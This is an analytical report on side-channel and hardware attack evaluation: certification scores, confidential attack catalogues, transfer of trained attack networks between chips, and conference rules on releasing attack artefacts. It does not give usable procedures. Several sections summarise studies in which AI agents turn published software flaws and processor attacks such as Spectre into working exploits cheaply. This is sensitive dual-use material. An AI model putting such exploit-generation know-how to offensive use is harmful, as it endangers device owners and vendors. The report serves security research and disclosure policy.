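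### A confidential catalogue and a public one

The scoring tables are public, but the smartcard industry's list of attacks to try is not. *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, by Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues, describes the list as a confidential document on the attacks the industry considers relevant. A working group of certification bodies, laboratories, chip makers and card vendors maintains it. ENISA's public text only outlines attacks and refers readers to the certification bodies for detailed descriptions and reference scores.

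GlobalPlatform lets anyone read and share its PSA Certified catalogue. For many of the attacks, the 60-page document gives a description, a score for each factor and tests that a laboratory might run. It is a guide for evaluators and chip vendors and contains no ready-made attack tools. PSA Certified's top level stops at attacks scoring 24 points, whereas the smartcard bands run to 31 and beyond. GlobalPlatform is more guarded about a wider catalogue of hardware and software attacks, which a newer group is writing. According to O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, the group admits at most two people per member company and requires a non-disclosure agreement.

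The industry has good reasons for caution. O'Donoghue, who chairs that group, points out that smartcards often protect secret keys shared by a whole class of devices, so the loss of one key is catastrophic. Smartcards are also difficult or impossible to update, while connected devices more often have their own keys and receive regular patches. In GlobalPlatform's scores for fault injection, an attack that must disturb every target device scores 20, but one that exposes a shared secret scores 13, because a layman can then use the result within an hour.

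Smartcard attacks also do not need to stay secret forever, since ENISA puts the normal life of a card generation at about three to five years. Keeping a procedure confidential for that long protects most of the cards it could have broken, while an embargo of a few months would not. Confidentiality probably helps the catalogue too. Competing companies are more likely to report a weakness in their own products to a closed group than to the public, and the developers and laboratories in that group can act on it. The re-scored example supports confidentiality, since detailed procedures took more points off the attack's score than the trained model did.

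Outsiders, however, cannot check the list. Azouaoui and colleagues, who include staff of the chip maker NXP and the card maker Idemia, credit the industry with far more rigorous testing than the main American standard requires. But they note that the industry gives no scientific grounds for including or excluding an attack, so nobody can tell whether the list represents the state of the art. The best attack on a product may combine methods that are not on the list. This worry is not only theoretical, since about 80 evaluations missed EUCLEAK, a flaw in a widely used family of secure chips. Companies outside the group, such as a small maker of door locks, have to rely on public material like GlobalPlatform's.

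### How far to trust the points

The points are negotiated judgements rather than measurements. Testing a new chip takes a laboratory about three months, so evaluators extrapolate to longer attacks, and they often estimate the exploitation phase without carrying it out. The developer can challenge the score before certification, and if the developer and the laboratory still disagree, the certification body decides. Evaluators could plausibly differ by one or two points, and one point can separate two bands.

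Standaert's complaint that the meaning of "practical" changes over time also applies to the points. GlobalPlatform thinks specialised equipment will inevitably become standard as prices fall, and ENISA already classes a high-end graphics card as standard. Attack methods change too, and ENISA warns that machine-learning attacks can defeat protected chips that resist attacks without a learning phase. BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, has published guidelines on using machine learning in side-channel evaluations. O'Donoghue's 2026 slides list AI agents as a new topic in estimating how long an attacker needs to find a software vulnerability. A score therefore applies to the day of the evaluation, and the same attack would have scored fewer points later even if nobody had released code or models.

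O'Donoghue also thinks the tables fit software badly, because they were designed for smartcards and hardly consider attacks with several parts. One of his examples, an exploit against the protected area of Qualcomm phone chips, combines four vulnerabilities, each worth 6 to 8 identification points by itself. Evaluators score a chain as a single attack, so the official tables would give it about 9 to 11 points for an expert with standard equipment and a few weeks or months of work. That is little more than the score for one of the vulnerabilities, even though anyone who downloads the finished exploit avoids having to discover all four.

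The most disputed points are those for secrecy. Slegers (2017), in *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security*, worked out how a chip could reach the 31 points needed for the top band. An attack scores 24 points if it takes an expert more than six months with specialised equipment and only public information, and is then quick to repeat. Slegers allowed up to 7 more points if the attack needs guarded design information, bringing the total to 31. Extra time or bespoke equipment can also supply the missing points, but a chip can reach the top band because its maker keeps the design secret.

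Such secrecy can be a real obstacle to attackers. For ANSSI's protected AES program, Azouaoui and colleagues found that attackers who had the source code, and who knew the chip's random masks during the learning phase, needed fewer than 2,000 measurements to narrow the possible keys enough for a quick search. That is less than a fiftieth of the number that had shown nothing in the preliminary test. Secrecy mattered less for an unprotected implementation of elliptic-curve cryptography. Strong attacks remained possible without the code, because an attacker could try a few natural guesses about how the programmer had written it.

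Design information thus helped the attacker greatly in one case and much less in the other, but the tables award points according to how well the manufacturer guards it. ENISA itself does not accept "security by obscurity" as a defence against software attacks. Standaert's objection that designers cannot build a proof on a secret applies especially here, because publication can suddenly remove the points. If 6 of a chip's 31 points come from critical design information and a researcher publishes that information, the score falls to 25, although the chip has not changed.

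## Experiments with released models and with attacks rebuilt from papers

Certification points estimate the effort behind an attack, while a few experiments measure it more directly. Some researchers have tested a trained network on a chip that wasn't used to train it, which shows how much a stranger could do with published weights. Others have tried to rebuild an attack from its published description, by hand or with an AI system, which shows how much withholding the code slows down skilled readers.

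### GPAM and its four targets

Google published unusually detailed measurements of its general attack model, GPAM. *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a test tool for chip makers. Engineers developing a chip need to learn of a leak within hours or days to keep production on schedule. Earlier attack networks were too slow because a specialist had to prepare the traces and redesign the network for each new target. GPAM works on raw traces and tunes itself automatically. Its developers do not expect it to replace specialists, whose custom attacks still do better against high-value targets.

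The researchers tested GPAM on four programs that carry out the central calculation of a digital signature, which a security key produces when its owner logs in to a website. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, and an attacker who learns a few bits of that number for enough signatures can calculate the private key. GPAM had to guess those bits from a power trace. All four programs ran on an NXP microcontroller and used its built-in cryptographic accelerator. One relied on the accelerator alone, which always takes the same time and so resists timing attacks but not power analysis. The other three also masked the secret number with random numbers, one by addition, one by multiplication, and one by both.

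| Protection | First byte guessed correctly | Top four bits guessed correctly | Training time on one graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant time only | 100% | 100% | 1 hour |
| Additive masking | 78.80% | 94.83% | 24 hours |
| Multiplicative masking | 66.22% | 96.39% | 48 hours |
| Both kinds of masking | 8.60% | 71.86% | 150 hours |

Blind guessing would give 0.39% for a whole byte and 6.25% for four bits. The training traces came from one chip and the traces behind the accuracy figures from another of the same type, which the team kept for the final test. For all three masked programs, the guesses were accurate enough to recover the private key, usually within a few minutes on a desktop computer. The team simulated part of the key recovery because the chip never produced complete signatures.

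In the paper's ethics note, the team concluded that "these results do not warrant a coordinated responsible disclosure" because it had attacked research programs rather than products. That is fair for the attacked code, which no customer depends on. But specialists had considered masks of this size safe, and a commercial product may well use the same schemes. The finding weakens a whole family of protections, but as with ASCAD, there was no obvious vendor to warn.

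### What the weights are worth

Google's experiments also show that chip designers and evaluation laboratories were better placed than outsiders to train these networks themselves. During training, Bursztein and colleagues gave GPAM the random numbers that the masked programs had used, which a designer or laboratory would have but an outsider normally would not. When they repeated some of the training without these numbers, accuracy on the first byte fell from 78.80% to 0.29% for additive masking, which is no better than guessing, and from 66.22% to 22.81% for multiplicative masking.

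GPAM needs the inside knowledge only during training, and afterwards works from the victim's traces alone. Somebody who downloads a network for the additive masking could therefore identify the first byte in about four traces out of five, whereas training one without the inside knowledge would have failed. Experiments rarely measure the value of weights this directly. With a commercial secure element, almost nobody but the manufacturer would have the knowledge to train such a network. The advantage of downloading one is smaller here because the chip is on sale and the masking schemes are public, so a reader could program a board and record the random numbers, as Google did.

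Collecting the traces took longer than training the networks. Each of the four sets took several weeks to several months to record, and together they fill 7.5 terabytes. For the program with both kinds of masking, accuracy began to rise only after training on about 110,000 of the 122,880 traces, so a team that stopped a little earlier would have seen no sign that the attack could work. Google also published the traces, so for any one target the weights save a downloader at most about six days of computing, instead of the months they would save if the traces were unavailable.

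"General" describes GPAM's design rather than its weights. For a new combination of chip, algorithm and countermeasure, the user has to record new traces and tune the network again. Tuning it for ASCADv2, the harder of the French datasets, took 29 days of GPU time, or about seven hours for each combination of settings tried. Eight GPUs could do this in under four days, for less than $2,500 at 2023 rental prices. In their introduction, the researchers say that adapting GPAM takes "a few hours of GPU time", which fits one combination of settings but not the whole search.

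The retrained GPAM design needed about 80 traces to recover the key on ASCADv2, while specialists who had prepared the traces by hand needed 60. On two protected AES designs from a 2023 contest, GPAM found leakage in both but did not recover a full key from either, using as many traces as the best entries had. Older attack networks did worse when Google retrained them on its own traces. Two published designs recovered the first byte from the unmasked program at least 91% of the time, but both failed against additive masking.

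These partial successes help a defender more than an attacker. An engineer who learns that a new chip leaks has reason to change it even if nobody has yet recovered a key, whereas an attacker needs the whole key, or enough of it to search for the rest. A general recipe that reliably finds leaks but often fails to recover the whole key therefore favours the chip maker, provided the chip maker runs it before the product ships.

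Published networks also become outdated. GPAM's saved models, like Google's first tutorial code, need an older version of their software library, as Bursztein and colleagues warn on the release page.

### Moving a network to another chip

GPAM lost little accuracy on a second chip. On further traces from the training chip, it predicted the first byte correctly about 85% of the time for additive masking and 66.5% for multiplicative masking, compared with 78.80% and 66.22% on the second chip. This is good evidence that weights trained on one chip can work on another copy of it when one team measures both with the same kind of equipment.

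Other researchers have seen much larger losses. *Practical Approaches Towards Deep-Learning Based Cross-Device Power Side Channel Attack* (2019) addressed the limits of networks trained on a single device. *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* (2024) covers an experiment in which a network trained on one device failed to predict another of the same design. A similar network, trained on 10,000 traces from each of four devices, reached 99.9% accuracy on a device it had never seen. In *EM-X-DL* (2020), training on ten devices gave an average accuracy of about 91.5% on ten others with noisy electromagnetic signals. According to *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026), which concerns eavesdropping through phones, tests on the training device can overstate an attack's accuracy by an order of magnitude.

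Someone who downloads a trained network would use it on a different chip, with a different measurement setup in a different room. Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position*. A team in Munich and a team at Google in Zurich recorded the electromagnetic emissions of the same type of microcontroller running AES without countermeasures. Neither team visited the other's laboratory. The researchers then trained networks on one team's traces and tested them on the other's.

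The networks still found leakage, but with "a significant performance drop". Small differences affected the results. One laboratory had at first unknowingly used a slightly different version of the chip, and the teams confirmed that the two versions differed. They also found that varied training traces helped more than a larger number of similar ones. On older public recordings, a network trained in the usual way ranked the true byte behind an average of 68 wrong candidates when applied to a second copy of the chip, compared with 127.5 for guessing. More varied training reduced that average to as low as 18. For a more modern chip, it reduced the average only from 91 to about 70.

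AES built into the hardware was much harder to attack. After moving to a second chip and another room, the Zurich team failed to recover the key from 128,000 traces. With a larger recording, it recovered the key at only a few measuring positions, each of which needed around 660,000 traces. Someone who has a measurement bench and downloads weights for such a chip gets a head start, but still can't steal the key quickly.

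Poor portability also hurts defenders. Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues point out that it makes results hard to reproduce and forces development teams to discard traces when somebody moves the equipment. But a defender can retrain on their own chip, which a thief with only the victim's device cannot do. Adapting an existing network to a new device takes far fewer traces than training from scratch. One group did this with traces whose key it did not know, although it also needed the original training traces. For that method, publishing the training traces together with the weights could help an attacker more than publishing either alone.

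Researchers who want their work to be reproducible have good reason to train on several devices and in several laboratories. But this also makes their weights more useful to attackers than weights trained on a single chip, which may be of little use to them. If the target is a product in use, a team that has shown its weights work across chips should think harder about publishing them than a team that has not.

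Networks that researchers cannot reproduce are also less useful to attackers. Karayalcin and colleagues found full reproduction difficult, but they describe the best attacks as able to break several targets with a single trace. In an earlier survey, Picek, Perin and colleagues (2023) counted 183 papers on deep-learning attacks in six years and named the need to tune the networks as the main disadvantage of these attacks. Published settings spare a reader that tuning.

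### Two weeks with EUCLEAK

In late 2024 the security consultancy NCC Group was asked to reproduce EUCLEAK, a flaw in Infineon's secure chips that some 80 evaluations had missed, and had two weeks to do it. Thomas Roche and others at the company NinjaLab had found the flaw in a two-year project with many dead ends. They had shown that an attacker could use it to extract the private key from a YubiKey, a popular security key, and so clone the device.

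In the fortnight described in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025), the team could not get in time the commercial probes that NinjaLab had used, so it built its own. It also lost part of the schedule to equipment faults. By the end, it had captured the signal and recognised the same regions of interest as NinjaLab, and it could make out the tiny features that leak the key. It ran out of time before recovering a key, which would have required slightly cleaner measurements and then extensive data processing.

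In NCC Group's web summary, dated three days after the report, Kondziela refers to the steps the team took "to successfully replicate this attack in a period of two weeks". The report claims success only in capturing the signal. A reader of the web page alone might conclude that a competent team can go from a paper to a cloned security key in two weeks, which the evidence does not show.

NinjaLab had to discover that the chip leaked and where to look. NCC Group learned both from NinjaLab's publication, which probably accounts for most of the difference between NinjaLab's two years and NCC Group's few weeks. Published code would have helped with the data processing, which the team never reached, but not with the probe, the faults or the quality of the signal. Nobody knows whether the unfinished work would have taken another two weeks or several months, so NCC Group's experience doesn't show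 how long missing code would delay an attack. Kondziela expects the same equipment to work on other targets, and probably more easily, because Infineon's chip is one of the hardest.

### AI systems and known software flaws

NCC Group tried to rebuild an attack from a paper once, with one team, whereas researchers can give an AI system hundreds of published flaws and count the successes. Most of these tests use ordinary software flaws rather than side channels, so they are indirect evidence, but they show that turning a description into code is quickly getting easier.

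*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) introduced CVE-GENIE, a team of AI agents that starts from an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, rebuilds the vulnerable program and writes a working attack. According to *FORGE* (2026), it succeeded on 51% of 841 flaws at $2.77 each. Most of its failures came from trouble setting up the old software, limits on time or money, and technical errors. Success rates like this need careful checking, because AI systems sometimes produce fake attacks or attack a mock-up. CVE-GENIE's developers checked for both by hand when choosing language models.

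Later tests gave similar or better results. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents reproduced 47 Linux kernel flaws in one configuration, at an average of $4.70 per flaw, and 56 in another, at $4.00. Both averages count the failures. The better configuration took about 19 minutes per flaw. The tool in *PoCEvolve* (2026) starts from a security fix. It produced a working attack in 71.7% of cases when it also had a report on the flaw, and it cost less than ten cents per flaw in its main setting.

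In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models only the public description of each flaw, and the models produced valid attacks for 8% of the flaws. When the researchers added the relevant functions from the vulnerable program, the best model reached 54%. The improvement came from the target's code, which is often public, rather than from attack code. Azouaoui and colleagues similarly found that having the source code of ANSSI's protected AES program made a strong side-channel attack far easier.

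Ready-made attack code may matter less to an AI agent than to a person. In experiments for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), an agent exploited known flaws about as often without pre-built attack modules as with them. But the agent often had public proof-of-concept code to start from either way, so the experiments did not compare having attack code with having none.

LLM agents still struggle with complicated environments. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested three leading agents on 80 real flaws. They handled flaws in simple libraries well but consistently failed when the target needed several connected programs and a login. A physical side-channel attack requires much more, since the agent's program has to work with a bench, a probe and a chip.

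### AI systems and processor attacks

Microarchitectural attacks lie between ordinary software flaws and physical attacks, because they need no lab equipment but depend on hardware details that manufacturers often leave undocumented. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* explains why they are hard to rebuild. Papers often leave out engineering details that seem scientifically minor, and an unannounced change in a new processor generation can stop an attack from working. The original code is also sometimes missing or broken, and researchers who want to compare a new attack with older ones still have to rewrite dozens of them.

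*uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write two well-known attacks of this kind. Spectre exploits work that a processor begins in advance and then discards, and Prime+Probe detects another program's activity from the timing of a shared cache. The researchers asked each of three language models to write each attack ten times, unaided. GPT-4o produced a working Spectre attack twice, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder never did. None of the models produced a working Prime+Probe attack.

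The researchers then gave the models notes on their mistakes. The notes came from comparing failed attempts with known working code, and a human expert corrected some of them. GPT-4o needed an expert's help with five of its eight notes on Spectre, while Claude Sonnet 4 needed none. With the notes, success rates rose to 60–100% for Spectre and 70–80% for Prime+Probe, depending on the model and processor. On the main test machine, a run cost $1.15 to $3.01 and took four to seven minutes.

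This experiment shows that working attack code can still be useful after it stops running on new machines. The researchers report that each public example fits one processor and one victim program, and that adapting it to another takes an expert. Notes drawn from the example let a non-expert produce versions for three different processors, including one from a different family. Defenders can use this method to test every machine their company owns, and attackers can use it to reach machines that the original code could not attack.

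Dipta and colleagues argue in their ethics statement that the tool helps defenders more, because defenders can test their systems today while the success rates suggest that attackers would have "a lot more work" to do. The success rates are weak support for this, because the paper also presents them as proof that non-experts can use the tool. A better argument is that the tests were much easier than stealing a key from somebody else's server. A Spectre run counted as a success if it recovered half of a secret that the researchers had planted in a small test program, and a Prime+Probe run only had to show a measurable difference in timing. The researchers published the tool and the notes.

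The 20% that GPT-4o managed unaided also understates what an attacker could do. If each try has an independent 20% chance, ten tries give an 89% chance of at least one success, and the user can run each one to see whether it worked. The models are also old, since GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. *ExploitGym* (2026) gave newer models up to two hours per task to turn software flaws into working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. The usual defences were off in those runs, and switching them on reduced the success rates substantially.

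### Removing one artefact at a time

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing each level of release, although it covers machine learning in general. The team chose in advance one result from each of 100 papers at a major 2025 conference and had four AI agents try once to reproduce it. The papers fell into three groups according to what was released with them.

| What the agent received | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
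|---|---|---|
| Paper, code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Paper, code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Paper and public data only | 33 | 15% |

Success fell by about a third when the weights were missing, then by nearly half when the code was missing too. Even with the complete package, the agents failed more often than not. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so the agents mostly gave up or went wrong rather than running out of resources. Their most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. People have done better. In a sustained effort cited by Salunkhe and colleagues, Raff (2019) reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without using the original code.

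Authors decided what to release, so the groups were not split at random, and papers without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. Three of the four agents were open-weight models that ran on the university's own cluster, so stronger systems might have narrowed the gaps.

Released code often does not run. Olszewski and colleagues, cited in *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026), studied a decade of papers from leading security conferences and found that 60% came with no code and that 56% of the released artefacts would not run. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), tools built on language models created a working environment for many papers that had runnable code. AI makes it easier to do without published code, but it also makes that code easier to use, which gives researchers a reason to be careful with code that nobody could previously get to run.

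### How much delay missing code buys

Withholding attack code for known software flaws now gives little protection. An AI system can rebuild about half of the attacks or more, in minutes and for a few dollars, and an attacker can use it on each new fix as it appears. The remaining attacks still require skilled people, so withholding code still has some value for complicated flaws.

Processor attacks are a less settled case. If working code for a similar attack is already public, withholding another example protects little, because an attacker can draw notes from the public one. It could still be worth withholding code for a new type of attack until most machines have the fix, since no similar example is public and the models in *uGen* mostly failed without notes. Defenders would lose some testing in the meantime, and better models will shorten the time that withholding helps.

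Physical attacks probably depend least on code. NCC Group's team spent its two weeks on measurement, and the published research helped it more than any script would have. Trained weights can be harder to replace than code. Google's attempt to train a model against additive masking as an outsider failed completely, and a better programmer, human or AI, would still have lacked the random numbers used for the masking.

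None of these experiments gave the same paper to two matched groups and the code to only one, which would measure the delay properly. They covered few targets, and most of the physical ones were development boards. AI systems have had little testing on physical side channels, and *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers had not systematically studied language models for discovering and analysing side channels. Google, the Munich laboratory and NCC Group are far more skilled than most readers of a paper, so their results exaggerate what a hobbyist could do with downloaded code or models. But the AI tests mostly used models that newer ones have surpassed, so they probably understate what the same hobbyist could do with AI help.

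## What tool users report and what conferences require

Experiments with released code and models mostly involve expert teams, so they show little about who uses such releases day to day. The fullest evidence about everyday users comes from the community around ChipWhisperer, an open platform. For *An Open Source Ecosystem for Implementation Security Testing*, Aysu, Ganji and colleagues interviewed 72 people from that community by video and four by email to learn whether tools like ChipWhisperer could grow into a shared open system for testing chips.

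### What ChipWhisperer users report

The interviewees came from different regions and professions, and the researchers counted how often each subject came up.

| Subject | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Using it for side-channel attacks | 66 |
| Using it for fault injection | 36 |
| Active community on forums and Slack | 37 |
| Hard to scale up or combine with other systems | 56 |
| Thin documentation for advanced uses and newer devices | 28 |
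| Steep learning curve | 20 |
| Results hard to reproduce | 15 |
| Dependence on one company, NewAE, for boards and support | 14 |

One person may account for several mentions, so the counts show only roughly how many people agreed. Aysu and colleagues also report "over 90% usage" in academic teaching and research, which probably describes the interviewees rather than universities in general. They write that academia and industry have adopted thousands of the kits, but give no sales figures.

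The 66 mentions of side-channel attacks don't show whose devices the users attack. An engineer testing a product and a thief stealing a key from it do much the same thing with the board. Aysu and colleagues report no interview with anyone who attacks devices for gain, and such a person would be unlikely to volunteer for a video call with university researchers.

The researchers also favour openness. Their paper argues for an open system, and the US National Science Foundation funded the work through a programme that supports such projects. They mention offence only to reassure the US Department of Defense that it could still adapt open tools privately for "advanced offensive capabilities". They do not discuss misuse, although a well-funded criminal group could adapt the tools in the same way.

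We can learn more about attackers from the complaints than from the praise. The learning curve left many students confused after their first experiment, even though ChipWhisperer comes with tutorials and a forum. A hobbyist thief would meet the same difficulties, probably without a teacher, which supports O'Flynn's warning that the user has to understand the theory. But they also hold back a small device maker that wants to test its own product. To remove these difficulties, Aysu and colleagues plan an index of open projects and datasets, teaching that goes beyond the tutorials, standard interfaces and better hardware. If the plan works, it will help both the device maker and the thief learn faster.

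### Why companies open their tools

Free tools let a company look for leaks before it pays a laboratory for a formal evaluation. Aysu and colleagues point out that the main standards for such evaluations do not specify the test procedures.

Some of these tools come from firms that sell security testing. eShard, which makes software for testing embedded devices, opened the core of its commercial side-channel product in 2019. Timon (2019) explained in *Scared* that the company wanted to share its expertise and give people a professional framework to build on. It kept the interactive displays and other advanced features for paying customers and charges for commercial use of the free part, so the library also advertises the paid product. eShard says the library is mainly for academics, students and professionals who want to learn the basics, but a licence will not stop criminals from using it.

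One method in SCADL, Ledger's deep-learning library, examines how a network reaches its guesses and can also detect leaks. Neither company's announcement names a product that the tool helped to fix.

eShard demonstrates its library on 20,000 traces from a public contest in power analysis, much as Ledger does with ASCAD. Public datasets therefore help people build testing tools, which is still a step away from building a better countermeasure.

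Defensive work is more clearly visible in the archive of TCHES, the hardware journal of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose papers appear at the CHES conference. Saarinen (2024), who chaired the journal's artefact review that year, sorted the 30 artefacts by type in *Artifact Evaluation and Reproducibility (at CHES)*. Ten were attacks, seven were countermeasures, and most of the rest were implementations of ciphers or other cryptographic hardware. IACR's *Transactions on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems 2026* lists 60 artefacts. Judging by their titles, about ten are attacks and at least fifteen are protections or ways of checking them.

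Attack and defense papers often concern the same algorithm. The 2026 volume includes two papers on ML-KEM, a new encryption standard meant to withstand quantum computers. One presents a framework for designing protected hardware, and the other studies attacks on masked software. Anyone writing a new masked version can test it against those attacks.

### Tools that find leaks and tools that recover keys

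*Design Tools for Side-Channel-Aware Implementations* (Buhan, Batina and colleagues, 2022) reviews about two dozen programs, published between 2003 and 2021, that predict a device's leakage from a model of it. These programs can help a designer find a leak without measuring the finished chip, and in some cases before the chip exists.

Buhan and colleagues considered whether such tools could help somebody extract a key and judged the risk to be limited. They argued that the tools help designers find the root cause of a leak, whereas attackers care less about the cause and want the key.

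The argument holds up well for tools that work from a chip's design documents, because usually only the manufacturer and its trusted clients have those documents. It is weaker for tools that build their model from measurements of an existing chip, because an outsider can use them on a third party's chip without its full design. Attackers may also care more about the causes of leakage than the survey allows. Knowing where a chip leaks doesn't reveal its key, but it can save a lot of searching, as it probably did for NCC Group with EUCLEAK.

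The argument does not apply to tools built to recover keys. Timon writes that eShard's library has everything needed for "complete side-channel analyses", and that its simple commands let users concentrate on attack strategy and results. The commands also give beginners an easier start. Such a tool reduces the skill an attack requires, whoever uses it.

Defenders nevertheless have a good reason to want key-recovery tools. Buhan and colleagues note that exploiting a leak is the most straightforward way to verify it, and that protections that are secure in theory often fail in practice. The usual alternative is a statistical test in which engineers record traces with a fixed key and with random keys, then check whether the two averages differ at any point in time. The test can confirm that a chip leaks but cannot prove that it doesn't.

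Saarinen also points out that the test's original pass mark becomes harder to meet as traces get longer, even for a sound chip, and that nobody can rule out that some teams repeat the test until the chip passes. An attack that recovers the key proves that the chip can be broken, which the test cannot do. If the attack fails, the designer learns only that this particular attack failed.

What people could already do without a key-recovery tool is therefore a better guide to who gains from it than the tool's purpose. When eShard released its library, it compared the speed of six side-channel frameworks, including its own, ChipWhisperer's and Ledger's. A competent attacker already had several to choose from and gained little from one more library of standard methods. A tool makes more difference when it publishes a method that only private laboratories had before.

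### Open by default at USENIX Security

Conferences increasingly decide how much researchers release. In slides from 2024, Saarinen identified a trend towards having to justify *not* publishing artefacts. The USENIX Security Symposium, one of the four leading security conferences, has taken this trend furthest.

For the 2026 symposium, USENIX Security required authors to share a paper's artefacts at submission as a condition of acceptance. A committee then checked that the same material was on a permanent public archive, and a personal website or GitHub page was not enough. Authors who wanted to withhold something had to explain why, and if the reviewers disagreed, the authors had to release it or have the paper rejected. Under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, failing to share can lead to immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance.

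Accepted reasons for withholding included licences, confidentiality agreements and ethical concerns. USENIX's examples of ethical concerns were interview transcripts and zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the vendor has had no time to fix. Authors still had to publish whatever was not sensitive. For sensitive material, USENIX recommended archives that let authors approve each request for access. This is a useful compromise for weights trained on a product in use, because authors could share them with laboratories without letting anyone download them.

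USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), which gives the rules for 2027, lists models with code and datasets among the artefacts that authors should release, so trained attack networks are public by default. It widens the exception by accepting "adversarial risk" as a reason to keep an artefact private. It does not define the term, so authors and reviewers must judge whether a particular network is dangerous. USENIX prefers that authors show reviewers the withheld material in confidence.

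At the same time, USENIX relaxed its ethics rule. According to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*, every submission to the 2026 symposium had to attest that its authors had read the ethics guidelines and considered the ethics of the research. For 2027, an ethics appendix is only "strongly encouraged", while the appendix on artefacts, which covers code, remains compulsory. A team can now submit an attack without writing anything about misuse, though reviewers can still ask about ethics and reject the paper over it.

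USENIX also lets authors delay publication until the symposium opens. For a paper accepted in the first 2027 cycle, that adds about seven months. That could be enough time for a vendor to update its software, but not to replace a generation of cards.

### Voluntary sharing at the hardware journal

TCHES, where much of the research on physical side channels appears, lets authors decide whether to release their material. The *CHES 2026* call from IACR encourages them to submit source code or other material that reviewers need to check a paper, and invites papers on new public datasets. The call has no rule on ethics or on warning vendors, though it refers authors to a separate page for other policies. According to IACR's *Artifact Archive*, the association's conferences and journals allow authors to submit artefacts. IEEE S&P, one of the four leading security conferences, "strongly" encourages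 sharing for 2027 but does not require it.

IACR awards badges to good artefacts. To earn the "functional" badge, an artefact must include all the key components, the scripts and data for the experiments, and enough documentation for readers to run it. It must also be good enough for others to reuse and extend. Reviewers work with authors to improve their artefacts.

These are sensible standards for science, but they also lower the cost of an attack, as the re-scoring of GlobalPlatform's template attack showed.

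None of the badges requires a check for misuse. Rani (2026) observes in *Beyond Reproducibility* that artefact evaluation mainly tests whether the material works and does not aim to spot security risks. Automated checks on 1,388 artefacts from the four leading conferences flagged 132,431 possible problems before Rani removed the false alarms. Those checks look mainly for weaknesses in the released code rather than for attacks that work as intended. The conferences' evaluation would miss both dangers.

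### How often authors share

Of the 101 papers that TCHES accepted for 2024, 30 (29.7%) came with artefacts. The rates were much lower at two of IACR's general cryptography conferences, Crypto (8.4%) and Eurocrypt (12.4%). The number of TCHES papers with artefacts rose slowly from 20 in 2021 to 31 in 2025, according to the statistics page *CHES*. IACR's list for 2026 has nearly twice that many, although sharing is still voluntary. Some of the increase may reflect a larger number of papers.

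Sharing at USENIX Security jumped when it became compulsory. The statistics page *USENIX Security* lists 142 evaluated artefacts in 2024 and 394 in 2025, the first year of the mandate. ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security* calls such mandates the most effective way to raise participation. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, are less sure. They searched nearly 9,000 papers published at the four leading conferences since 2000 for links to code and data. Sharing had risen steadily, but recent policy changes did not consistently bring further increases, though they coincided with a move to more stable hosting.

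The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Many authors were probably already posting code on their own sites, and the mandate sent it to a committee and an archive. If so, the rule made fewer attacks public than the jump suggests. But it did make the code harder to withdraw, since a permanent archive is meant to keep material available after its authors lose interest or change their minds.

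The mandate also brought in many artefacts that nobody had tested. The total nearly tripled, while the number whose results the committee reproduced rose from 99 to 150. Even tested artefacts can be difficult to reuse, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse*.

The size of side-channel recordings can make them hard to share openly. Saarinen reports that IACR, which relies on volunteers, had to make some very large datasets available only on request because of technical and financial limits. This kept some of the most useful training material off the open web. IACR has since been considering a free public archive run by CERN, the European physics laboratory, which would remove this unintended barrier.

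### Do conferences reward attacks over defences?

Compulsory sharing rules treat attacks and countermeasures alike, but researchers may have more reason to write up attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that this is the case in AI security. The papers cited in 16 review articles included 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 2.1 to 1 at security conferences and journals, 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security, and 1.12 to 1 at AI venues.

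Zhang traces the gap to how reviewers judge the two kinds of work. An attack only has to succeed once, perhaps under favourable conditions, to count as a discovery. A defence has to hold against many attacks, including ones designed to beat it, without slowing the system too much, and a later paper may still break it. Defences are also expensive to build. One of the reviews, on stealing neural networks through physical side channels, cites 70 attack papers and 16 defence papers. The attacks it covers need fairly accessible laboratory equipment, while good protection may mean redesigning the hardware.

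The counts depend heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. The five most lopsided each cover a single type of attack, whereas a review of methods for proving that a network is robust cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. Companies also publish little about how they protect their products, which makes defensive work harder to see. The reviews concern AI security, and only one covers physical side channels. TCHES's artefacts look more balanced, with ten attacks and seven countermeasures in 2024 and apparently more protections than attacks in 2026.

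Zhang's paper also considers the counterargument that a field has to learn how systems fail before it can protect them. Attack research can also show that a threat was overstated, as when one review found some threats to AI training weaker than earlier papers had claimed. Side-channel research offers strong examples for the counterargument, since without published attacks designers might have kept trusting ANSSI's protected AES code and the masks that GPAM broke.

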